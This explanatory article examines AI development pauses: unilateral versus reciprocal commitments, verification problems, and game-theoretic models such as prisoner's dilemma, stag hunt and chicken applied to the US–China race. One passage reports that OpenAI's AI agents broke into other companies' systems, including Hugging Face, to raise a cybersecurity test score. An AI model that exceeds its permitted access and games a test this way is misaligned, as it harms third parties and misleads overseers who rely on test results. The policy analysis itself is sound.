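# Unilateral and Multilateral Pauses in AI Development: Reciprocity, Verification and Arms Control

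## What makes an AI pause unilateral, conditional or multilateral?

On 6 December 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the US AI industry should pause development only as part of a global move that includes China. He called China's chances of joining "very low" but added that "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

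An AI pause is a halt to the development of models more capable than the best existing ones. Supporters fear that developers are building systems faster than they are learning to control them, and hope to use the time for safety research. A pause is unilateral if a country stops regardless of what others do. A country that promises to stop if its rival stops has made a conditional promise, but it has not paused yet. A pause is multilateral if several countries stop on common terms. Most of the argument concerns the United States and China because they lead the field. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts American models about seven months ahead of those of China, the next closest state.

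The public debate began on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its 31,810 signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. They asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all key actors, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. *Against Coercion* (2026), an essay on AI alignment, records that no pause followed. Developers went on to build much stronger systems.

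For a lab that was willing to stop when its competitors were not, the signatories' only answer was a government moratorium, which raises the same question for states. A few days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) responded to the worry about foreign competitors by arguing that six months was too short for them to catch up. That argument depends entirely on the length of the pause, so people who now want a pause of several years cannot use it.

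### What a pause stops and what it leaves running

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work that advances them. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) adopts a more exact test: a frontier model comes close to or exceeds the average capability of the most capable existing models, and differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. Under either definition, the set of frontier models changes over time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in March 2023 but is now far less capable than the leading models.

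A pause therefore has to set a limit, and the choice of limit affects leaders and followers differently. A common ceiling, such as "nothing more powerful than GPT-4", binds only the developers who have already reached it. Those behind can keep training and close the gap without breaking any rule. Freezing each party at its current level instead would preserve the leader's advantage and give the follower less reason to sign.

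*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a leading and a following country, divides a country's computing power among serving customers (*i*), research that makes models more capable (*x*) and safety research (*s*), so that *i* + *x* + *s* = 1. At full speed, half of the computing power goes to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. In the model, a pause stops capability research by setting *x* to zero, while customers keep the models they have, safety research continues, and the stock of chips and data centers keeps growing.

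In the same model, Gan distinguishes two dangers. The step hazard is the danger of training a stronger AI system, whose properties nobody yet knows, and the state hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use. A pause removes the step hazard at once but leaves the state hazard, which shrinks only as safety researchers learn more.

In a slowdown, *x* falls but stays above zero. Amodei (2026), its best-known advocate, calls this pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that pacing means taking enough time to align and safeguard models and having outside evaluators confirm the work, without halting training or technical progress. Gan uses the word more broadly and counts a pause as one way of pacing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematical statistician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving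 at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to easing off the accelerator when the driver ought to stop. Häggström assumes that nobody can see the edge coming, whereas Amodei assumes that a slower driver can learn to see it, and that an extra year or two of alignment research would greatly reduce the risk. If Häggström is right, a slowdown mostly delays the accident.

Some measures that look like a pause only slow AI development. Many proposals would cap the computing power used to train a single model. Finke points out that such a cap does not pause progress, even if it is below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms continue to improve models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts this and proposes restricting some AI research as well. Halting a single training run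 has even less effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that a six-week delay to a pretraining run, the long first stage of building a model, would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days if other research continued. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the figure is slightly too low, but it would have to be very wrong to matter.

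A moratorium is a pause that a public authority orders. It stops the same work as a voluntary pause, but a company that continues the work under a moratorium breaks the law. People use the word loosely, and Alaga and Schuett apply it to the whole request in the 2023 letter.

A ban stays in force until someone lifts it. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Such a ban would forbid less than a pause, since developers could keep improving models below that level, but it might last much longer.

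### From stopping alone to stopping together

Commitments to pause differ most in what happens when the rival keeps going.

| Commitment | In plain words | If the rival keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional unilateral pause | We stop. | The pause continues. |
| Unilateral pause with an expiry date | We stop until a set date. | The pause continues until that date, then lapses unless renewed. |
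| Pause with a reciprocal condition | We will stop if you stop. | No pause begins. |
| Bilateral agreement | We both stop, on these terms. | The rival is in breach, and the other side can respond. |
| Multilateral agreement | All who sign stop, on these terms. | A signatory is in breach; an outsider is not, and the signatories must decide whether to go on. |

An unconditional pause is easiest to defend for someone who doubts that a rival can exploit it. The essay *America First* opens with the idea that if only one country can produce a frontier model, the United States could perhaps slow AI progress without other countries' agreement.

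An expiry date limits the risk to a country that pauses first. A pause can also end with an event instead of on a set date. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while the United States and China negotiate, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei's condition reverses the order, with the countries negotiating before pausing.

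A reciprocal condition is also less definite than it sounds. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, summarizes Amodei's condition as a verifiable global freeze that includes China. That summary doesn't specify whether "global" means every country or only those with a serious AI industry, who decides that China has frozen its development, or what evidence that decision requires. The parties to an agreement have to settle such points before anybody stops. A party that makes a one-sided promise can leave them vague for years, and can always find that the other side has not done enough.

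The most detailed current proposal for a bilateral agreement is Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each side declares its computing power, and training takes place only in data centers that inspectors audit. Finke considers a multilateral treaty that the NATO members and China sign but some less capable states do not. Outsiders are a particular weakness of multilateral agreements. Finke expects that one likely reason for abandoning the treaty would be a non-signatory with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories. A more technical proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), describes a global "pause button" that would block training runs above an agreed size.

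### Two meanings of "conditional"

People use "conditional pause" for two different rules. Under a capability trigger, a developer pauses when a model shows a specified dangerous ability, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon. Under a reciprocal condition, a developer pauses when other named parties pause too. If one of those parties refuses to pause, the reciprocal condition is never met, however dangerous the models become, whereas a capability trigger can still lead the developer to pause alone.

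OpenAI paused its own model training in July 2026 without waiting for competitors. Its AI agents had broken into the systems of other companies, including the model-hosting site Hugging Face, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

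Amodei has made promises of both kinds. In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, a condition that does not mention China. A week later, he made China's participation a condition for a pause by the US industry as a whole. The two statements concern different actors, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But if Anthropic lost confidence in safety while China was racing, the company would have promised to stop and its chief executive would have advised the other US labs to continue.

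People disagree about whether a pause should wait until models show dangerous abilities. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and he compares studying them to doing psychology on bacteria. On that view, a later pause is worth more than an early one. The 2025 *International Agreement* counters that nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire dangerous capabilities, so a trigger may come too late, and it prefers conservative limits set in advance. These points can both be true, since stronger models do teach researchers more, but tests may still miss when they become dangerous.

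Alaga and Schuett, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, showed in 2023 how the two kinds of condition can work together. Their scheme for companies has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on that model and on similar ones.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their similar work too.
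4. The developer contains and studies the model and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that started the pause.

Besides halting training, the developers would hold back deployment, restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. But the halt covers only models similar to the one that failed, and the scheme includes no measure of similarity.

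In this scheme, the first developer stops because its own model failed, and the others stop because they have been told. Each agreed to this when it joined, so none makes its pause conditional on the others' at that point. Reciprocity matters earlier, when companies decide whether to join. Alaga and Schuett expected developers to accept the burden of a pause only if, among other things, their main competitors took part.

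Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a coordinated pause, which differ in how firmly they bind developers. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers sign a contract with penalties, though a company could still pay the fine and carry on. In the third, one auditor tests everyone's models and tells all participants when to stop. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett favored the common auditor as the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept. They also noted that where each company has its own auditor, a developer that has fallen behind might want to abuse the arrangement by triggering a pause to catch up.

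The scheme's largest gap is that it leaves to later research the question of how dangerous a model's capabilities must be to trigger a pause. Experts already largely agree on the principle. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93 percent thought labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

### Companies, countries and the missing authority

Competing companies face much the same problem as competing countries. According to a summary by a centre at Fudan University, a 2026 Anthropic report supported a coordinated slowdown or pause among leading laboratories and warned that one laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less. Employees of AI companies made a similar case in a July 2026 open letter. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted a way to verify that a slowdown was happening, with the same rules for every company at the same time.

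When the companies are all in one country, its government can make a pause compulsory, which is the fourth version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, and punish a company that cheats. It can also relax competition law, which in the United States and the European Union may forbid rival firms to agree to hold back products. Alaga and Schuett suggested a limited exemption if coordinated pausing proved important enough. The US government has already shown that it can hold back American models. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls.

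If Congress ordered every American lab to stop, the pause would be collective among those companies, since no lab would fall behind another American lab. It would still be unilateral between countries, because Congress cannot order a laboratory in Beijing to stop. Export controls can make that laboratory's work slower and more expensive, but they don't require it to pause.

A foreign state takes on such a duty only by consent, and no regulator has the authority to make the two governments honor it. Finke considers an arrangement in which the signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Without this or a similar arrangement, he expects a great power that has signed to face few material constraints, and thinks its main reason to comply would be to avoid the damage cheating would do to its reputation.

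## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

In July 2026, Axios called the AI labs' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but a lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. Opponents of a pause make the same argument about countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country a few months behind might stay behind permanently, so the temptation to break an arms-control agreement would be too strong. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes that passage to dispute it.

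In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, even though both countries would prefer that both stop. Three other games also look like a race from the outside. In one, a country would stop if it trusted its rival to stop. In the other two, a country can be better off stopping even if its rival keeps going.

### Four games

In game theory, a game has players, choices for each player, and a payoff for each player in every combination of choices. The payoff is a number for how much the player values that outcome, including wealth, security and survival. A player's best reply is the choice with the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A dominant strategy is a choice that is the best reply to everything the other player might do. In an equilibrium, each player's choice is a best reply to the other's, so neither gains by changing course alone, though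 the outcome can still be bad for both.

If two countries can each race or pause, four games matter here:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is dominant. The only equilibrium is a mutual race, although both countries prefer a mutual pause.
- In the stag hunt, also called the assurance game or trust dilemma, the best reply is to copy the other country. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can settle for a rabbit alone. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both countries prefer the pause. Fear alone can keep them racing, much as in the security dilemma, where one state's defensive arming alarms another.
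- In chicken, the best reply is to do the opposite. Two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve, and both crash if neither does. There are two equilibria, and in each of them one country races while the other pauses.
- In the fourth game, sometimes called harmony, pausing is dominant.

### One model that gives all four

Suppose that winning the race safely is worth W = 10 to a country, a rival's safe win is worth L = 4, a mutual pause is worth 7 to each country, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. These numbers are illustrative. The pause is worth the same as an even chance of winning a race that has no risk of catastrophe, so only that risk gives the countries a reason to prefer the pause.

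If one country races alone, catastrophe follows with probability p₁, and otherwise the racer wins. The racer can expect (1 − p₁) × 10 and the country that paused (1 − p₁) × 4. If both race, catastrophe has probability p₂ and each country wins half the time, so each can expect (1 − p₂) × 7. Four pairs of probabilities produce the four games. Since the countries are alike, one country's payoffs are enough:

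| Game | p₁ | p₂ | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.1 | 0.2 | 7 | 9 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Stag hunt | 0.4 | 0.5 | 7 | 6 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Chicken | 0.1 | 0.6 | 7 | 9 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Pausing dominant | 0.4 | 0.7 | 7 | 6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

In the first row, a country does better by racing than by pausing, whether its rival pauses (9 against 7) or races (5.6 against 3.6). Both therefore race and get 5.6 each, although each would get 7 if both paused.

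In the stag hunt, a country does best by matching its rival. If the rival pauses, pausing brings 7 and racing brings 6. If the rival races, pausing brings 2.4 and racing brings 3.5. With these numbers, a country should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above 52 percent. In chicken, it should pause only if it thinks that chance is below 29 percent. A reputation for recklessness is then an advantage, because a rival that expects a country to race will prefer to pause. In the last row, pausing is better whatever the rival does, by a wide margin if the rival pauses (7 against 6) and a narrow one if it races (2.4 against 2.1).

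Two comparisons decide which game it is. Against a rival that has paused, pausing is better when (1 − p₁) × 10 is less than 7, that is, when the risk from a lone racer is above 30 percent. Against a rival that is racing, a country gets (1 − p₁)L by pausing and (1 − p₂)(W + L)/2 by racing. Pausing is the better reply when

(1 − p₁)L > (1 − p₂)(W + L)/2,

which rearranges to

(1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁) < 2L/(W + L).

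The left side is the fraction of the chance of avoiding catastrophe that remains when a second country joins the race. The right side is 8/14, or about 0.57, when W = 10 and L = 4. Pausing is therefore the better reply only if the second racer removes more than about 43 percent of that chance. The left side is 0.89 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.83 in the stag hunt, but 0.44 in chicken and 0.50 in the last game.

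Whether a country should race against a rival that is already racing depends on how much danger its own entry adds, rather than on the total risk, because it cannot remove the rest by pausing. Suppose that, without a catastrophe, the country gets 4 if it pauses while its rival races and 7 if both race, and that a catastrophe leaves it with 0. If the probability of catastrophe is 90 percent whether one country races or both do, pausing is worth 0.4 and racing 0.7, so the country should race. If a lone racer is perfectly safe but two racers bring a 45 percent risk, pausing is worth 4 and racing 3.85, so the country should pause, even though the risk when both race is half as large as in the first case.

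The other factor is how bad the rival's victory would be. If L falls from 4 to 2, the threshold falls from 0.57 to 0.33. Even with the same risks, chicken then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the game in which pausing was dominant becomes a stag hunt. Two advisers who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about which game their country is in, because only one of them thinks it could tolerate the rival's victory.

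Mateusz, in an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, gives reasons to think that the race could end without a decisive advantage for the winner. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed in all three, so it would need far more than superiority to impose its values on China. If the winner lacks a decisive advantage, the loser's payoff, L, is higher. But Mateusz also warns that such a race could end in a standoff like the Cold War or in a very destructive war.

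Mateusz also quotes an argument that the contest is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line. In the worked model, this means p₁, the probability of catastrophe if only one side races, is close to 1. Neither side would then want to race alone, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. Even so, pausing is the dominant strategy only if catastrophe is certain or a second racer adds enough danger.

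### Models in which a second racer adds no danger

Most published models that compare racing with restraint leave out that extra danger, so in them racing is always the best reply to racing. They can differ only in whether a country would race against a rival that holds back.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* has the simplest model. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. Otherwise, the winner gets W and the loser gets −W, unless the winner loses control of its AI, in which case both get a much worse payoff, D. Only the first system to arrive matters, so a second builder doesn't change the risk. The race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the probability of losing control exceeds W/(W + |D|). This threshold is 50 percent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if it is nine times as bad.

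This answers the commentator Hunter Ash's claim that restraint makes no sense unless the risk is "well north of 50%". It does not address Ash's other worry, that a country that held back could not retaliate if its rival secretly built a superintelligence and kept control of it. In a stag hunt, that fear is enough reason for a country to race.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, a research organization, draw the dividing line differently in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI, and each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that develops it gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both lose c. A country that keeps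 to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of developing AGI. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses it c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt if the gain is smaller.

With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.2, for example, the gain is 1.8, so any shared cost above 1.8 makes mutual caution an equilibrium. But nobody in this model can pause, and the careful outcome still ends in AGI, so the result supports an agreement on safety standards more directly than an agreement to stop. Abraham and colleagues also note that their results could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one, a possibility the worked model adds.

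*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) concludes that the AI race is a stag hunt, starting from the premises of people who want the United States to race. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that each premise makes the race more dangerous for the country that wins it. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before the project is finished. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its owner's survival if the owner lost control of it. The few people in command of the system could also overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

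Katzke and Futerman give each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. In the worked stag hunt above, the chance had to be better than even. Both games are trust dilemmas, and the amount of trust they require differs only because their payoffs do. Katzke and Futerman chose their numbers to illustrate the structure of the game, but their conclusion that cooperation can survive imperfect verification depends on the gap between 10 and 1 being about right.

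They also show how a rational state can reason its way to building a superintelligence. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of one it builds. It also thinks that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. It then builds, because the 10 percent risk is smaller than the 20 percent risk. In the worked model, this view of Chinese dominance corresponds to L = 0, and the threshold for stopping against a racer falls to zero.

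Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, starts from a similar attitude but reaches a much bleaker result. Tan asks when a country should deploy AGI, given that its rival may deploy first. In the model, the loser gets almost nothing, and a catastrophe hits both countries whoever causes it. The harm from a catastrophe is therefore the same whether a country deploys now or lets its rival go first, so only the prize affects its choice. As a result, countries deploy even when the expected value is negative, under conditions Tan calls the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe makes this region larger, because it lowers the value of deploying without giving either country a reason to wait.

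Tan contrasts this with the RAND model, in which countries choose before the race has started, but in both models a country should race if its rival is racing. The models differ on whether there is ever a time when both countries could choose restraint. Tan's remedies also show how much depends on the winner taking everything. One is to share the prize with the loser, which in the worked model means raising L. The other is to make the party that deploys an unsafe system pay for the damage, but no court could enforce that against a great power.

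*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma from how it defines each country's payoff, which is the country's own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This payoff leaves out the danger of misaligned AI, so a country that pauses while its rival continues must lose. The definition may describe how some officials think, but the model cannot show whether they are right to ignore the danger.

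In a second RAND analysis, the answer depends on which factors the model includes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China whose equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse, but adding cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation.

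### How competition and information change the danger

There are two reasons to expect a second racer to add danger. First, the loser's system might also cause a catastrophe. If it can, according to a comment under the LessWrong post, pausing is the dominant strategy whenever the risk is high enough, not only when catastrophe is certain. Second, competitors cut corners, which is the subject of the oldest formal model of an AI race.

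*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

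More teams usually mean more danger. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams. With μ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If e falls to 0.5 while μ stays at 1, two teams take every precaution and the risk falls to zero.

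If the two teams in the first example learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because teams that find themselves close together cut safety to get ahead. A team that is far enough ahead can be careful and still win. Extra teams increase the danger, with one exception. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams reduce the danger because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

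Armstrong and colleagues did not give their teams the option of dropping out, but their formulas can supply some of the numbers for the worked model. A value of L = 4 on a scale of 10 corresponds to e = 0.6. With μ = 1, two teams that know each other's capabilities then run a 48 percent risk of disaster. A lone team would have no reason to cut corners, so its risk would be zero. The second racer therefore reduces the chance of avoiding disaster by 48 percent, slightly more than the 43 percent threshold, so a country deciding in advance whether to enter the race would do a little better by staying out. A small change in any of the numbers would reverse this result, but it shows that chicken and dominant pausing could occur in practice.

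*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model, a lead only makes victory more likely, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much more. Decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety greatly raises the chance of winning. It is still at least as safe for states to know nothing about anyone's capability as for each to know only its own. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy if the race is very decisive, but safer if luck plays a larger part, since states that discover a wide gap between them compete less. In one example, with capabilities ranging from 0 to 1.44, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than secrecy roughly when a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of victory.

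Their historical cases fit the pattern, although they chose the cases to illustrate it, not to test it. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they did not have, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly showed that the gap was narrow, and it started a race that the United States had until then given low priority.

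Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. In their model both countries are already racing, and part of the harm from a country's carelessness falls in the case where its rival wins. The country values that outcome less than winning, so it takes less care. In the worked model, a country can remove its own contribution to the danger by staying out, so the danger from a second racer is a reason to stop. The risk added by a losing racer can therefore encourage a country to stay out of a race, but also make it more careless once it is in.

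### War games and AI players

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on war games in which people played AI companies and governments. Races emerged between companies alone, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. Races between companies emerged especially when governments left AI development to the companies and ignored the risks. Governments tended to focus on competition with China, and labs on rapid development.

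These games suggest that people in such roles slide into racing easily, but they cannot show whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in both. To distinguish the two, an experiment would have to show what the same players do when they are confident that the other side has stopped.

Researchers have also tested AI models as players in these games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of AI behavior in strategic situations, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In one prisoner's dilemma, the model advises a defense minister who is negotiating limits on autonomous weapons. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits. These results are evidence about the models, not about governments, because the designers fixed the payoffs beforehand.

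### What the two-by-two table leaves out

The worked model treats the countries as equals, but a leader and a follower can face different payoffs. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) gave one country a lead and calculated how bad a loss of control would have to be for each country to prefer a pause. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model, a country that races and wins faces a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, while a country that pauses still has some chance of reaching superintelligence first and doing so safely.

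The table applies their formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part. The leader in this example would win 88 percent of the time if both countries made the same choice. The table expresses costs as multiples of the value of a safe win.

| Country | Pauses if the rival pauses, when the cost is above | Pauses even if the rival races, when the cost is above |
|---|---|---|
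| Either of two equals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader | 0 (always pauses) | 1.4 |
| Follower | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Between equals, a cost from 1.6 to 8.9 gives a stag hunt, in which each side pauses only if it expects the other to. When one side has a lead, a cost from 1.4 to 3.6 gives what Roussel and colleagues call subversion, in which the leader pauses whatever the follower does and the follower races to overtake it. Above 3.6 both pause, and the leader needs no assurance that the follower will. Inequality therefore eases the problem of trust but raises the minimum cost at which both sides will pause from 1.6 to 3.6. More uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing easier. Doubling the parameter for this uncertainty lowers the two thresholds for equals to about 0.8 and 2.2.

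Countries also choose more than once whether to race. In a prisoner's dilemma that repeats with no known end, each can hold back because the other would retaliate later if it raced. This fails if both know which round is the last. Both race in that round because nobody can retaliate afterwards, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. The arrival of AGI would end the game, but nobody knows when. In the repeated version of their model, Abraham and colleagues found that cooperation can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and the ordinary returns from careful development are higher than those from a mutual race. They assumed that the chance of arrival stays constant. If it rises over time, the threat of retaliation weakens as AGI gets closer.

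*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety, so the leader can reduce it by pausing but the follower cannot. The paper compares two patterns of play, racing and pacing. Only racing is an equilibrium when the hazard is low, both are at middling levels, and only pacing is when the hazard is high. In the pacing equilibrium, a follower always races to catch up, while a leader stops at a chosen distance above the safety level and waits. Pacing can be an equilibrium even though the firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster.

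Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, a stable arrangement could include both a pause by the leader and a sprint by the follower, and the sprint would not prove bad faith. The arrangement is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Even where a pause can hold, racing may also be an equilibrium, as it is in Gan's model of an agreement between two countries.

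With more than two players, each one bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts. In its scenario, which is not a forecast, racing takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, chosen for the labs' joint benefit, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk is about 4 percent. If only one lab keeps to the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost. Adding labs makes each one race harder.

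The last omission is that a country does not have a single set of interests. Roussel and colleagues mention the four-year presidential cycle in the United States, which can make a short-term gain more attractive than a long-term national one. A comment under the LessWrong post adds that powerful individuals might hope AI will extend their own lives. Investors also have a stake, since roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios.

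Suppose that such interests lead a government to value a mutual pause at 3 instead of 7, and that the risks are the same as in the stag hunt. Racing alone is then worth 6 to it and a mutual race 3.5, so it prefers even a mutual race to a mutual pause. Game theorists call this deadlock. The government would refuse to pause even if it were certain that its rival would stop.

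## Why do two promises to stop "if you stop" fail to produce a stop?

Suppose the United States and China each promise, "We will stop if you stop." A country breaks that promise only if its rival has stopped and it has not.

| United States | China | US promise | Chinese promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | Kept | Kept |
| Stops | Races | Kept | Broken |
| Races | Stops | Broken | Kept |
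| Races | Races | Kept | Kept |

Both countries keep their promises in the first row and in the last. They can pause together or race for years, and the promises favor neither outcome. This is the conditional-reciprocity problem. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) notes that it arises in the prisoner's dilemma whenever both players commit to matching each other.

The promises would still help if each country could rely on the other's. In the prisoner's dilemma example, reliable promises rule out racing alone (a payoff of 9) and pausing alone (3.6), which leaves a mutual pause (7) or a mutual race (5.6). Both countries then prefer the pause, much as in a stag hunt, but neither has promised to stop first.

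Many speakers say "only if" instead of "if", which commits them to even less. A country that will pause only if its rival pauses has ruled out pausing alone, but it has not promised to join, so it could keep racing after its rival stops without breaking its word.

### Why each side keeps waiting

If each country waits to see the other stop, neither stops. The country that stops first must pause alone until the other follows, and each made its promise conditional to avoid pausing alone.

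Even a country that wants to match another's pause can respond only to evidence of it. From the outside, a lab that has stopped training looks much like a lab between releases. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, asks how Washington would know Beijing was complying, and how Beijing would know an American lab had not secretly continued. In practice, each promise becomes "we will stop if we believe that you have stopped". Two countries could both stop, fail to convince each other, and start again.

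The two governments may also disagree about what counts as stopping. If Chinese labs stop training larger models but keep improving their algorithms, Beijing may say that China has stopped, and Washington may disagree. Without an agreed judge, each government decides for itself whether the other has met its condition.

A speaker can also choose a condition that is likely to fail. If a government thinks there is a 2 percent chance that its rival will stop, the expected burden of promising to join is one-fiftieth of the burden of pausing, but the government gets credit for the offer immediately. A government that badly wants a pause and one that would never accept it can make the same promise, and they will behave identically while the rival keeps going. Amodei doubted that China would join but also urged the attempt, so his doubt is not evidence of bad faith. Still, his promise alone is weak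 evidence of what he would give up. A government shows more by accepting a burden that makes a pause more likely, such as opening its data centers to inspectors before the other side has agreed to anything.

### Making the promises take effect together

A treaty can spare either country from having to stop first. Suppose a pause begins at noon on 1 March if both countries have signed by then, and neither has any obligation otherwise. With the payoffs above, if China signs, the United States gets 7 by signing and 5.6 by refusing. If China refuses, the United States gets 5.6 either way, so signing cannot hurt it. Kalai and colleagues describe a property sale that works the same way. The buyer and the seller can each sign any contract in the office, but the sale takes place only if both sign the same one. They have to talk beforehand to settle on a text, because many different contracts would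 leave both better off.

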